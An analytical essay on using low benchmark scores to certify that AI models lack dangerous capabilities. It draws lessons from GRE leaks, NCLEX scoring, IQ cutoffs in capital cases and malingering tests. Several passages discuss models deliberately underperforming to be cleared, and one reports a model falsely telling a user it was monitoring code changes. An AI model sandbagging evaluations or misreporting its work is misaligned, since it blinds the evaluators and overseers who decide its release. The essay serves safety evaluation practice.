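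According to court documents quoted in FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating*, two ETS test developers worried a year before the adaptive launch that groups of examinees would each memorise part of the pool and combine what they knew. FairTest, which campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests, reports that ETS still used a single pool from November 1993 to September 1994, and a second one for the next three months.

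After customers told Kaplan Educational Centers, a test-preparation company, that lists of questions were circulating, it sent employees to take the test once each and remember what they could. The Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) reported that 20 employees had collected 70% to 80% of the questions. Later reports give 22 test takers, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams* adds that they went to nine cities. Kaplan showed the questions to ETS but did not publish them.

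A simple calculation shows why so few people were enough. Suppose each test draws 60 questions at random from a pool of 300, and each person remembers half of what they see. One person would remember 10% of the pool, and 20 people together would remember 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A candidate who studied those questions would already know about 53 of the 60 on their own test. With a pool of 3,000, the same 20 people would recover about 18%, and the candidate would know about 11. In a real adaptive test, people of similar ability see many of the same questions, which makes it harder for them to recover the whole pool but makes the questions they do recover more useful to someone of similar ability. ETS's president, Nancy Cole, later named this overlap between the Kaplan employees' tests as one of her two main concerns.

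ETS suspended the computer-based GRE for the last week of December 1994, limited it for several months afterwards and sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. It also promised more item pools, hundreds of additional questions and more scrambling (*ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999*, The Daily Pennsylvanian, 1995). The lawsuit ended in January 1998, when Kaplan agreed to pay $150,000 and stop memorising ETS questions. The judge had already concluded that some questions reappeared often enough to make cheating possible, a flaw ETS had since corrected (Viadero, 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*). FairTest was less convinced by the fix, because nobody outside ETS had checked the new pools.

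Larger pools did not end the problem. GRE questions began appearing on websites in Asia in about 2002. The Harvard Crimson's *GRE Revisions Scrapped* reported that ETS spent four years and $12 million on a redesign, then dropped it because it could not find enough seats and test centres. *Potential Impact of Context Effects on the Scoring and Equating* (Davey and Lee, 2011) describes a later revision that kept nearly continuous testing but adopted a multistage design. Candidates in a multistage test get whole blocks of questions, and their results on one block determine how hard the next will be.

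An evaluator who runs a fixed benchmark on a company's servers is far more exposed to leaks than ETS was, because the company receives every question word for word in a single session and needs no team of memorisers. Drawing each test from a larger pool of questions would help as it did for the GRE, by leaving most of the questions unseen after any one test.

### How the NCLEX reaches a decision

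The NCLEX combines question pools, a calibrated scale and a cut score. Each pool held about 1,700 to 2,000 questions, according to *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT) Overview* (2012). NCSBN's board of directors reviews the passing standard every three years, using the judgements of an expert panel and other evidence.

For each question, the computer first picks the subject that would bring the exam closest to its planned mix of content. It then chooses a question in that subject that the candidate should have about a 50% chance of answering correctly, leaving out any the candidate saw in an earlier attempt. After each answer, it re-estimates the candidate's ability.

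Since 2023, the exam has had between 85 and 150 questions, of which 15 are unscored, and a time limit of five hours. Once a candidate has answered the minimum number, the computer ends the exam as soon as it can place the candidate's ability above or below the passing standard with 95% confidence, which is how most exams end.

The Rasch model approximates the arithmetic. Each question that a candidate has a 50% chance of answering correctly provides 0.25 units of information, so after n such scored questions the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 ÷ √(0.25n). The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, and the exam ends when the passing standard falls outside it.

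| Scored questions answered | Standard error | Distance from the standard needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (the minimum) | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 135 (the maximum) | 0.17 | 0.34 |

A candidate whose estimate is 0.47 above the standard would correctly answer about 62% of questions whose difficulty matched the standard. Candidates more than 0.47 from the standard finish at the minimum length, while those within 0.34 usually reach the maximum. The table treats every question as right or wrong, but some questions on the current exam give partial credit, so the real figures differ a little.

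If the exam reaches its maximum length, the computer stops applying the 95% rule and passes the candidate if the final ability estimate is at or above the standard. In the simplified model, about 12% of candidates with a true ability 0.2 below the standard would pass a full-length exam, and so would half of those exactly at the standard. The computer also uses the final estimate alone if a candidate runs out of time after answering the minimum number of questions. A candidate who runs out of time before reaching the minimum fails.

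Checking the interval after every answer also makes wrong decisions about borderline candidates more common than they would be with a single check at 95% confidence, because each check gives a lucky or unlucky streak another chance to end the exam. Someone evaluating an AI model with the same stopping rule would need a stricter confidence level at each check to keep the overall error rate at 5%.

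### Accurate decisions and repeatable ones

A licensing board cares less about exact scores than about whether it passes and fails the right people. Decision consistency is the share of candidates who would get the same result if they took another version of the exam. Decision accuracy is the share whose result matches their true ability. An exam with a wrong answer key can be consistent without being accurate, because the errors in the key fail the same people each time.

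An older, undated document, NCSBN's *Reliability of the NCLEX examinations*, shows how to calculate consistency without testing anyone twice. For each candidate, NCSBN uses the ability estimate and its standard error to work out the probability that the person's true ability is above the standard:

P = Φ((estimated ability − passing standard) ÷ standard error)

consistency = P² + (1 − P)²

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard errors into a probability. The first term is the chance of passing twice and the second is the chance of failing twice.

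| Distance from the standard | P, for a candidate above it | Chance of the same result twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 standard errors | 69% | 57% |
| 1 standard error | 84% | 73% |
| 2 standard errors | 98% | 96% |
| 3 standard errors | Over 99% | Over 99% |

NCSBN averages these chances over all candidates, and reported that the average is usually 0.87 to 0.92. So even on a professionally run exam, 8 to 13 in every 100 people would get a different result if they took it again.

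The average depends heavily on who takes the test. Suppose an evaluator calculates it for 100 AI models. The 90 older models are three standard errors below the cut score, and the ten newest are only half a standard error below it. The average consistency is about 95%, but for the newest models, the only ones that still need a decision, it is 57%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. An evaluator should therefore report consistency for models near the cut score.

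Overall accuracy can also mislead. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability. The well-matched test from the first section, which 5% of capable models and 90% of incapable ones fail, would produce 2 or 3 false clearances and 95 false alarms, so about 90% of its decisions would be right. The nearly impossible test, which almost every model fails, would produce 49 false clearances and no false alarms, so its accuracy would be 95%. The second test would be more accurate overall even though it clears nearly every dangerous model, so evaluators have to report false clearances and false alarms separately.

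### Cancelling a score without proving misconduct

NCSBN may withhold or cancel a result if it has a basis to question the result's validity, even without evidence that the candidate did anything wrong. Its examples include unusual answer patterns and unusual score increases from one exam to the next. A candidate who loses a result this way can appeal and may get a free retest.

This approach is useful for AI evaluation. Evaluators who suspect that a model deliberately underperformed can rarely prove it, and a broken tool or an overcautious refusal could produce the same low score. They can withdraw a clearance without settling the cause, once the result no longer supports it. Retesting a model with the suspected fault removed also costs much less than retesting a person.

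A rule-out evaluation needs different warning signs from an exam. It should look for unusual falls in score, such as a new model doing worse on virology than its predecessor while improving at everything else. A fall may have an innocent cause. For example, a grading fault mainly explained Mythos Preview's poor result on evading DNA suppliers' checks. But even an innocent cause can make the low score less trustworthy.

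### Which mistake the exam is built to prevent

A licensing board's worst mistake is a false pass, which puts an unqualified nurse on a ward. Candidates want to pass, so the board can assume they are trying. Conditions that lower scores do the public little harm. NCLEX candidates, for example, can't bring notes, dictionaries, phones or handheld calculators. Someone who passes without these aids would presumably also pass with them, but someone who fails might have passed with them.

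A developer certifying that a model is below a capability threshold wants a low score, and the worst mistake is a score that is too low. Exam rules that protect patients can therefore increase risk if they are applied to a model unchanged.

| NCLEX rule | Effect on a nurse | Effect if used unchanged to clear a model |
|---|---|---|
| Too few answers before time runs out counts as failing | No licence | The model is cleared |
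| The final estimate decides at maximum length | Half of candidates exactly at the standard pass | Half of models just at the threshold are cleared |
| Aids are banned | Some competent nurses fail and try again | Some dangerous models are cleared |

The remedy in each case is to withhold clearance when a test is unfinished or inconclusive, and to allow any aid that a realistic attacker would have.

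A nursing student who gets hold of the exam questions can learn the answers. If a model memorises leaked answers, a rule-out evaluation will mostly produce false alarms, because the model looks more capable than it is. But a developer who wants a low score could use leaked questions to train a model to refuse or forget exactly the topics on the test, while leaving it just as capable on closely related ones. The model would then fail the test without deliberately underperforming, and could still help an attacker. Secret questions and exposure limits make this harder, which is a better reason to use them in a rule-out evaluation than preventing memorisation.

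### IQ scores in death penalty cases

Courts in the United States sometimes have to use a low score to help certify that a person is below a threshold. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that executing people with intellectual disabilities violates the Constitution. *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the Court left the states to decide who qualifies. The usual definition requires an IQ of about 70 or below, serious difficulty with everyday skills, and onset before adulthood. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so 70 is two standard deviations below average.

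Florida used an IQ score of 70 as a strict limit for claims of intellectual disability, and its courts rejected Freddie Lee Hall's claim because he had scored 71. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule by five votes to four because it ignored measurement error. With a standard error of about 2.5 points, a score of 71 means that the true score is probably between 66 and 76. If this range reaches 70 or below, the defendant must have a chance to present other evidence of disability. The Court's opinions in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) quote *Hall* on this range.

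A defendant who scored 75 could therefore still pursue a claim, because the lower limit of that score is about 70. To certify that a model is below 70, an AI developer with the same test and standard error would need a score of 64 or less, so that the upper limit is also below 70. Both rules use the margin of error to guard against the worse mistake, which is a wrongful execution in one case and the release of a dangerous model in the other.

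IQ scores also depend on the age of the test. Test publishers set the average at 100 by testing a sample of the population at the time. Average performance rose by roughly three points a decade through much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. A test with old norms compares people with an earlier, lower-scoring population, so their IQ comes out too high. At that rate, a score of 74 on 15-year-old norms corresponds to about 69.5 today. American courts have disagreed about whether to make this correction.

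The correction suits intellectual disability because the definition compares a person with other people living now. Most capability thresholds don't make this kind of comparison. Suppose virologists averaged 22% on a test in 2025, and a new group averages 40% because they have better software. A developer who raised the cut score from 22% to 40% would clear models that score between the two, although those models can still give a novice the same help. Updating the norms makes sense only when the threshold is defined by what a model adds to the tools people already have.

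### Combining several scores

*Hamm v. Smith* concerned how to interpret multiple scores from one person. Joseph Clifton Smith, whom an Alabama court had sentenced to death for murder, had taken five IQ tests and scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. His experts testified that four of the five scores were consistent with mild intellectual disability. According to Oyez, a legal archive, the state's expert argued that the scores together placed him just above that range.

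Smith's five scores averaged 74.6. If each score has a standard error of 2.5 and the errors are independent, the standard error of the average is 2.5 ÷ √5, or about 1.1. The 95% range is then about 72.4 to 76.8, which excludes 70. If all five scores share the same error, for instance because of old norms or practice at similar tests, averaging doesn't reduce it, and the range is about 69.7 to 79.5, which includes 70. The errors are probably partly shared, which would put the width of the range between these two, but how much they share can't be determined from the scores alone.

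A court could instead look only at the lowest score. The lowest of five noisy scores is usually too low, by nearly three points on average if the errors are independent. Using it is still defensible if it guards against the worse error, as Anthropic does when it uses the highest score from several snapshots.

The lower federal courts found Smith intellectually disabled. The Supreme Court asked the appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, to clarify whether it had relied only on the lower end of his score range or on the evidence as a whole. The Supreme Court later agreed to hear the case, but on 21 May 2026 it dismissed the case 5–4 without answering the question before it, according to *Hamm v. Smith Explained* by The Arc, a disability rights group. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the Court could not give meaningful guidance on multiple scores because even experts disagree, according to KPLC's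 *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama death penalty case* (2026). Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the dismissal would add to the confusion. The ruling that spares Smith from execution stands, and it rests on a broad look at the evidence rather than on his IQ scores alone.

Developers who run several capability tests have no settled rule for combining the results either. The legal cases suggest choosing a rule before the results come in. Otherwise each side can pick the average, the lowest score or the highest, whichever it prefers.

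Courts can also look at school records and early test results. Because intellectual disability begins before adulthood, these may date from long before the person had any reason to fake a low score. AI evaluators mostly lack this kind of evidence, and the nearest equivalent is the model's record during training. If a skill improves steadily across training snapshots and then disappears just before the official test, the evaluators should find out why before they accept the final score.

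### Catching people who try to fail

Someone facing execution may have a reason to score badly on a cognitive test, and so may a patient claiming compensation for a brain injury. Clinicians use tests of effort to check whether people are doing badly on purpose. In a common one, the Test of Memory Malingering, people look at 50 simple drawings and then pick each one out of a pair. Someone with no memory of the drawings should get about 25 right by guessing. A much lower score suggests that the person recognised the drawings and deliberately chose the wrong ones.

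| Correct answers out of 50 | Chance of a score this low or lower by guessing |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10.1% |
| 18 | 3.2% |
| 16 | 0.8% |
| 15 | 0.3% |

The 3.2% is how often pure guessing would produce a score of 18 or less, not the chance that a person with 18 correct answers is honest. The chance that at least one guesser scores that low rises with the number of people guessing, and is about 48% for 20 people.

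A careful faker would guess, score about 25 and pass this check. The test therefore has a second, much higher cut score. Even people with real memory problems usually recognise at least 45 of the drawings after seeing them twice, so a lower score on the second trial suggests poor effort. This cut score catches more fakers, but it can misclassify people with severe dementia as fakers, so clinicians have to interpret the result alongside the rest of the patient's history.

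The below-chance rule is harder to use on AI models. On a 100-question test with four options each, guessing gives about 25 correct answers and produces a score of 17 or lower only 3.8% of the time. But virology questions may have wrong options that look right, or the answer key may be wrong, so a model could score below chance without trying to fail. The clinical test avoids this because nobody has a misconception about which drawing they have just seen. On tasks with no options to choose from, such as breaking into a network, the chance score is close to zero, so a model can't score much below it.

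The second rule transfers better. An evaluator could mix in questions that look like part of a dangerous-capability test but are easy for any model as generally capable as the one being tested, such as finding a fact in a supplied document. A model that writes good software but can't do this is probably refusing, underperforming or hampered by a broken tool. The advice to treat failures on easier versions of a dangerous task as strong evidence of inability therefore applies only when those failures fit the model's other results. If the model does harder tasks of the same kind elsewhere, the failures are suspicious. A model with information about the check could still beat it by failing only the hard questions, as a person can in the clinic.

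### What changes when the test taker is a model

Evaluators can copy a model and give identical copies the same questions under different conditions, which a clinician can't do with a patient. For example, they can tell one copy that a high score will delay its release and another that a high score will speed it up. A large gap between the copies' scores would show that the result depends on motive as well as ability, although copies that recognized the experiment might behave alike.

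Copying also makes a false clearance much more serious. A wrongly cleared model may run as millions of copies, all with the same dangerous ability, while a wrongly licensed nurse works in one place with colleagues who may notice mistakes. The error rates that boards tolerate for individual licences are therefore a poor guide to what is acceptable for a model.

AI models are also easy to retest, which helps. NCSBN has to estimate decision consistency from a formula, but AI evaluators can measure it by running a model on two forms of the test and checking whether the verdict is the same. They can also keep adding questions until a borderline case is clear, whereas NCSBN stops at 150 because candidates get tired.

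Easy retesting lets a developer keep testing a model until one test clears it. NCSBN limits nursing candidates to eight attempts a year, at least 45 days apart. Suppose a model's true score is 52%, the cut score is 50%, and a 100-question test clears models with 41 correct answers or fewer. The model has about a 1.8% chance of being cleared on any one test, but about a 30% chance of being cleared at least once in 20 tests with fresh questions. A waiting period would do little to prevent this, because a developer can test many copies of the model on the same day. Evaluators should instead register every attempt in advance and base the verdict on the combined results.

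To apply NCSBN's ban on repeating questions to AI, evaluators should treat a new model as a repeat candidate if an earlier model from the same company has taken the test. A model may not remember its first attempt, but its developer may have kept the questions, and they could end up in the next model's training data. At 100 fresh questions per model and six models a year, one company would use up 600 questions a year. That is feasible for multiple-choice questions but may not be for long practical tasks. If 50 of those tasks cost $1 million, as in Chan's estimate, a pool of 500 would cost $10 million, and each model would still be tested on a tenth of the pool.

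The lasting licence is the hardest exam practice to transfer to AI models. A nurse usually becomes safer as she learns on the job, so her pass stays useful. A model is certified because it lacks a capability, so any learning makes the certificate less reliable. Someone can train it further, connect it to new tools or give it documents it didn't have during the test. NCSBN can check a candidate's palm veins to confirm that the right person is sitting the exam. An evaluator can check that a model's weights are the ones it tested, but this would not reveal new software around the model. The certificate would have to specify both the weights and the software, and a change to either should lead to a new test even if the certificate has not expired.

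## How developers and regulators use benchmarks to clear models today

A low benchmark score is most reliable as evidence that a model lacks an ability when the model is far behind the best ones. Evaluators already have little reason to suspect that such a model has the ability, and it usually fails by a wide enough margin to allow for bad luck and imperfect prompting. They can then use a cheap public benchmark to decide whether the expensive tests are needed.

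### Screening weaker models

Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, uses a benchmark as a screen in its safety policy, which METR quotes in its comparison of twelve companies' policies. If a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to the policy before it releases the model or develops it much further. If the tests aren't ready, Magic will stop development until they are.

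Under Magic's policy, a score below 50% on the programming benchmark only postpones the tests for dangerous capabilities. Those capabilities are hacking, AI research, self-copying and possibly biological weapons. Programming skill is plausibly necessary for all of them except biological weapons. For biological weapons, the benchmark works as a screen only if a model that is weak at programming is also weak at virology, which might not be true of a model with specialized training.

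METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leaders, closes that gap. Under the template, a developer can rely on cheap tests as long as three conditions hold:

1. The model scores below every mark on a set of general benchmarks, with the marks set conservatively below the best models of early 2024.
2. It scores below every mark on a few cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research, with the marks set well below human experts.
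3. The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If any condition fails, the developer must start fuller testing. METR leaves the marks blank but supplies reference scores. On ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%. On BioLP-Bench, experts averaged 38.4% and GPT-4o scored 20%. A developer following the template would therefore choose a mark well below 20% on BioLP-Bench.

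Requiring a low score on every test makes false clearance rarer. If the tests' errors were independent, a model whose true score is exactly at the cutoff on each of five tests would score below all five cutoffs only about 3% of the time. The requirement also causes more false alarms, but at this stage they only lead to more testing.

Public benchmarks are better suited to clearing models than to most other uses. Anyone can run them and compare the result with well-known models, and leaked questions are more likely to raise a model's score and trigger unnecessary tests than to hide an ability. The developer has to fix the questions as well as the cutoff score. METR's reference score of 48.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench comes from problems dated April to June 2024. On a harder set, a 50% cutoff would clear stronger models.

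The reference models must also be safe. People have used the models of early 2024 widely for more than two years, which gives evidence about their safety that no test before release could. Being behind the leaders isn't enough to clear a model if the leaders' older models were already dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 only with its AI Safety Level 3 protections against misuse and theft. A company ten months behind the leaders in December 2026 could have a model about as capable, and would need to run the full tests.

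G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, presumes that its model is below a capability threshold if it scores lower on relevant open benchmarks than another organisation's model that evaluators have found to be definitively below that threshold. This saves work, but if the evaluation of the other model was wrong, the presumption may be wrong too.

Better tools or further training can raise a model's score above a threshold it previously missed, so Microsoft repeats its first-stage screen at least every six months. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test quarterly, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. METR found that, as of December 2025, only seven of the twelve policies included a commitment to fully elicit a model's capabilities, and Magic's policy was among the five without one.

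### How 16 employees came to decide

By early 2026, Anthropic's strongest models were passing the tests it had used to clear earlier models. Opus 4.6 was the first model to cross the rule-out marks on all six of Anthropic's short computational biology tasks. It also solved almost all the hacking challenges in Cybench with 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic said its existing benchmarks could no longer track progress in hacking. Anthropic's policy had no formal capability threshold for hacking, so the hacking tests could not show that a model was below one.

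Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold was the ability to do an entry-level AI researcher's whole job. Opus 4.6 had also passed most of the automated tests for this threshold, and Anthropic decided to discontinue them. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. Five of them initially answered that the model could already do the job, or that it probably could within three months if given better tools.

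After contacting those five, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model could be made into a replacement, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The other 15 participants put the chance below 50%.

Anthropic had not set a cutoff for the survey in advance. It said only that it would expect many positive answers, across most kinds of work, if a model had reached the threshold. Staff thought that Opus 4.6 lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large bodies of code. But several thought it had enough "raw power" for the job, and with some help it had sometimes done a junior researcher's week of work in less than a day. The median employee estimated that the model had doubled their productivity.

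The survey for the previous model, Opus 4.5, did have a pass mark, but a weak one. Anthropic would judge Opus 4.5 to be below the threshold if a majority of staff thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and a majority estimated that it made them less than three times as productive. Anthropic could therefore have cleared the model even if a quarter of the staff had said it could already replace a junior colleague. People who work with a model every day may be wrong about it, but if one in four of them thinks it has crossed a threshold, the chance that it has is not negligible.

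### METR's review of the survey

METR reviewed Anthropic's broader argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The survey was the main evidence for that argument, and Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and other unpublished material. METR accepted the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate.

The lowest answer to the key question was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%. The reported result would have been the same whether all 15 employees thought the chance was 40% or one in a thousand. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

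The wording may have encouraged reassuring answers, because the table containing the key question said it was about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR's own experiments on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

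METR also questioned whether ruling out full automation was enough. A model might be able to do most of every employee's job without being able to replace any one employee. If AI ran all the experiments, wrote the code and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, progress could still become dangerously fast.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. Evidence from public use comes too late to inform the decision to release a model. It is also a poor check for weapons capabilities, because the first clear evidence of one could be an attack.

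### A policy with less emphasis on passing and failing

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs these decisions. Under the old version, it had to decide which AI Safety Level each model needed, so its reports focused on whether a test ruled a capability threshold in or out. It still has to address whether a model has crossed its thresholds, but now puts more emphasis on its overall risk assessment. If the safeguards for a threshold are already in place, Anthropic may spend less effort deciding whether a model has reached it.

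Anthropic also replaced the AI R&D-4 threshold with one for models that have enough access and independence to do serious damage if they turned against their developer. It described the new threshold as similar in spirit, and accepted that it covered Claude Mythos Preview and probably several older models. Anthropic made the threshold for automated research much higher. A model reaches it if it can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. Anthropic therefore no longer had to settle the question it had put to the 16 employees.

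A good argument for the change is that a developer that protects a model as if it were dangerous gains little from proving that it isn't. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, and applied safeguards against that anyway. But when a developer relies on safeguards, outsiders need convincing evidence that they work, which a capability benchmark can't provide.

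### Clearing Mythos Preview

Anthropic relied mainly on expert ratings to decide whether Mythos Preview was below the higher threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. More than a dozen specialists rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Anthropic would have treated it as a meaningful signal of danger if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had given a 4. No expert gave a 4, the median was 2, and only two biology experts gave a 3.

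This result was reasonably far from the threshold. None of the 12 experts gave a 4. If they were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of such experts who would give one is about 22%, which is below a third. The ratings themselves are a greater source of uncertainty. Several experts found the model most helpful in the areas they knew least about, and one warned that they might have been worse at spotting its mistakes there.

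In a separate trial, ten biologists with PhD-level training had up to 16 hours with the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the model had greatly improved at least one plan that was also credible enough to carry out, and if the results had differed from those of earlier models. No plan met the standard. This failure was informative because experts could consistently produce largely feasible scenarios, which showed that the task was possible.

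Finding no successes among ten participants is much better evidence that success would be uncommon than that it would be rare. If a quarter of such people could succeed with the model's help, a trial of ten would still find no successes about 6% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 26%. Even a low rate could matter, because a group with several capable members might need only one good plan.

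To assess whether Mythos Preview was below the new threshold for AI research, Anthropic looked at whether its models were improving faster than before and at examples of Mythos Preview's mistakes. It called the evidence about the rate of improvement noisy and backward-looking, and the examples subjective. It concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

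Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, mainly because of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction, so a developer that checked only the policy's thresholds would have had no reason to withhold the model.

### Clearing Opus 4.8 by comparison

In May 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 to the public with much less testing than Mythos Preview had received. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview, which it had already found to be below the thresholds for new weapons and automated research. It therefore ran only automated biology tests, with no uplift trials or expert red-teaming, and did not survey its staff again. It also collected examples of Opus 4.8 failing at real research work. In one, the model repeatedly told a user that it was monitoring code changes when nothing was monitoring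 them.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Virology quiz (VCT) | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| Evading DNA suppliers' checks (pathogens out of 10) | 7 | 0 |
| Designing RNA sequences (best design) | 10.06 | 11.22 |
| Predicting how RNA sequences perform | 0.786 | 0.768 |

On nine more general tests of life-science ability, Opus 4.8 did worse than Mythos Preview on seven, equally well on one and better on one. If the two models were equally good and the tests independent, Opus 4.8 would do worse on at least seven of the eight tests that weren't ties only 3.5% of the time. The results are therefore good evidence that Opus 4.8 is weaker at life science in general.

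A lower average score than an older model's doesn't establish that a new model is weaker at every dangerous task. Suppose an attack requires two steps. The older model succeeds at the first step 90% of the time and at the second 30% of the time, so it completes the attack 27% of the time. The new model succeeds at the first step 50% of the time and at the second 60% of the time. Its average is lower, at 55% instead of 60%, but it completes the attack 30% of the time. An attacker with access to both models could use the better one for each step and succeed 54% of the time.

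A comparison with an older model can therefore clear a new one only if the older model is at least as good at every skill that matters, or if the new model's advantages don't help cause the harm. The older model's clearance must also have enough margin to cover what an attacker could do with both models together. Mythos Preview was not on public sale, which makes attackers less likely to combine it with Opus 4.8, but they could still combine Opus 4.8 with another company's model.

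Anthropic examined the two biology results in the table that went against its argument. It attributed most of the gap on the test of evading DNA suppliers' checks to the grading script, which had wrongly penalised Mythos Preview. That removes the evidence that Opus 4.8 was better, but it doesn't show how well Mythos Preview would have done with a correct script. Anthropic said it didn't rely on this test for decisions about thresholds.

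For the RNA test, Anthropic added a measure that counted only the sequences with the highest predicted scores, because a real laboratory would build only those. Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 on this measure and Mythos Preview scored 0.214. Anthropic's reason for adding it is sensible, and the difference on the original measure was tiny. But a developer that adds a measure after seeing an awkward result can usually find one that gives a better result, so it should register the new measure for the next model and keep reporting the old one.

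Developers should examine the favourable results just as carefully. A broken tool could have lowered Opus 4.8's scores on the tests where it trailed, and checking only the two surprising results would miss it. The evidence for Opus 4.8 is also less direct than it looks, because it depends on two comparisons. Anthropic ran its human trials of Mythos Preview on an earlier version without safety training, and used automated tests to argue that this version was comparable to the final one. The case for Opus 4.8 then relies on comparing it with Mythos Preview.

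### Safeguards for models that no test can clear

When test results are inconclusive, a developer can treat the model as if it had reached the threshold. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Opus 4, which it released with stronger protections because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model had reached the lower of its two thresholds for weapons. Similarly, Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 to be below its threshold for AI research, but still prepared the report on sabotage risks that its policy would have required above that threshold.

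OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025, when it applied the safeguards for its "High" biological and chemical threshold to ChatGPT agent despite having no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's policy suits this approach because it covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. It also treats the results of a round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capability (quoted by METR).

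Suppose that leaving a capable model unprotected is 50 times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on an incapable one. The developer should then add safeguards whenever the chance that the model is capable is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. In the first section's examples, a model that failed the well-matched test still had a 1.4% chance of being capable, which is just low enough to go without safeguards, while a model that failed the too-demanding test had a 14% chance, far above the threshold.

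The calculation assumes that suitable safeguards exist. Under the version of OpenAI's policy that METR quotes, a model that reaches the top threshold, "Critical", requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security. Halting development is far more disruptive than adding a filter, so the developer has a much stronger reason to find that the model is below the threshold. Evidence that a model is below the threshold matters most at these high thresholds, where existing benchmarks are often saturated.

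Developers can also set cut scores for safeguards. xAI's policy allows the release of a model that answers fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 20, xAI would need to ask at least 59 questions, even if the model answered none of them.

### Safety margins

Google DeepMind defines its critical capability levels as the minimum abilities a model must have to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes. It has also used alert thresholds below those levels to give itself time to respond before a later model reaches them. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking in 2025. DeepMind concluded that the model was still below the critical level, and planned to test hacking ability more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

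In its template, METR asks developers to publish two scores. One is an early-warning threshold, below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the dangerous capability. The other is the developer's best estimate of how a model with the capability would score. Readers can then see the margin between the two and object if a developer quietly changes either one.

The margin between an early-warning score and the dangerous level has to cover progress between tests as well as measurement error. Suppose the scores of a developer's models rise by 3 points a month and it tests every six months. The early-warning score would need to be at least 18 points below the dangerous level, and lower still to allow for error and better tools. Even that may not be enough, since capability can rise suddenly. On AISI's hardest cyber range, the success rate went from zero to 100% of completed runs within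 one generation of models.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, lets developers use light tests to trigger further assessment. According to the text METR quotes, signatories run lighter evaluations, such as automated ones, at chosen points in a model's life, and these don't have to meet the Code's full testing standards. But they must also complete a full risk assessment before they put the model on the market.

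Under the Code, developers define their own measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so the developer always has a tier to rule out. If a model reaches the top tier, the developer must add a higher one and provide evidence that the model is below it.

The Code requires that evidence to come from at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Signatories must minimise the risks of bringing out too little of a model's ability and of the model deceiving its evaluators. A benchmark run once with default settings would probably not be enough. Signatories must also update their report if they have reasonable grounds to think new evidence has materially undermined their case, and at least every six months for their most capable models. If they can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable, they must act before going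 ahead.

California's Senate Bill 53, which focuses on disclosure, requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they define and assess their capability thresholds. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using models internally, by default every three months.

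The quoted provisions of the Code and the California law don't name a benchmark or set a cutoff score. That is reasonable, since a cutoff written into law could be out of date within months. But a regulator then has to judge each developer's choice of test and cutoff, which requires expertise and access to the results. A developer could meet the California disclosure rules with a weak test if it described the test honestly.

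### Replacing benchmarks with people

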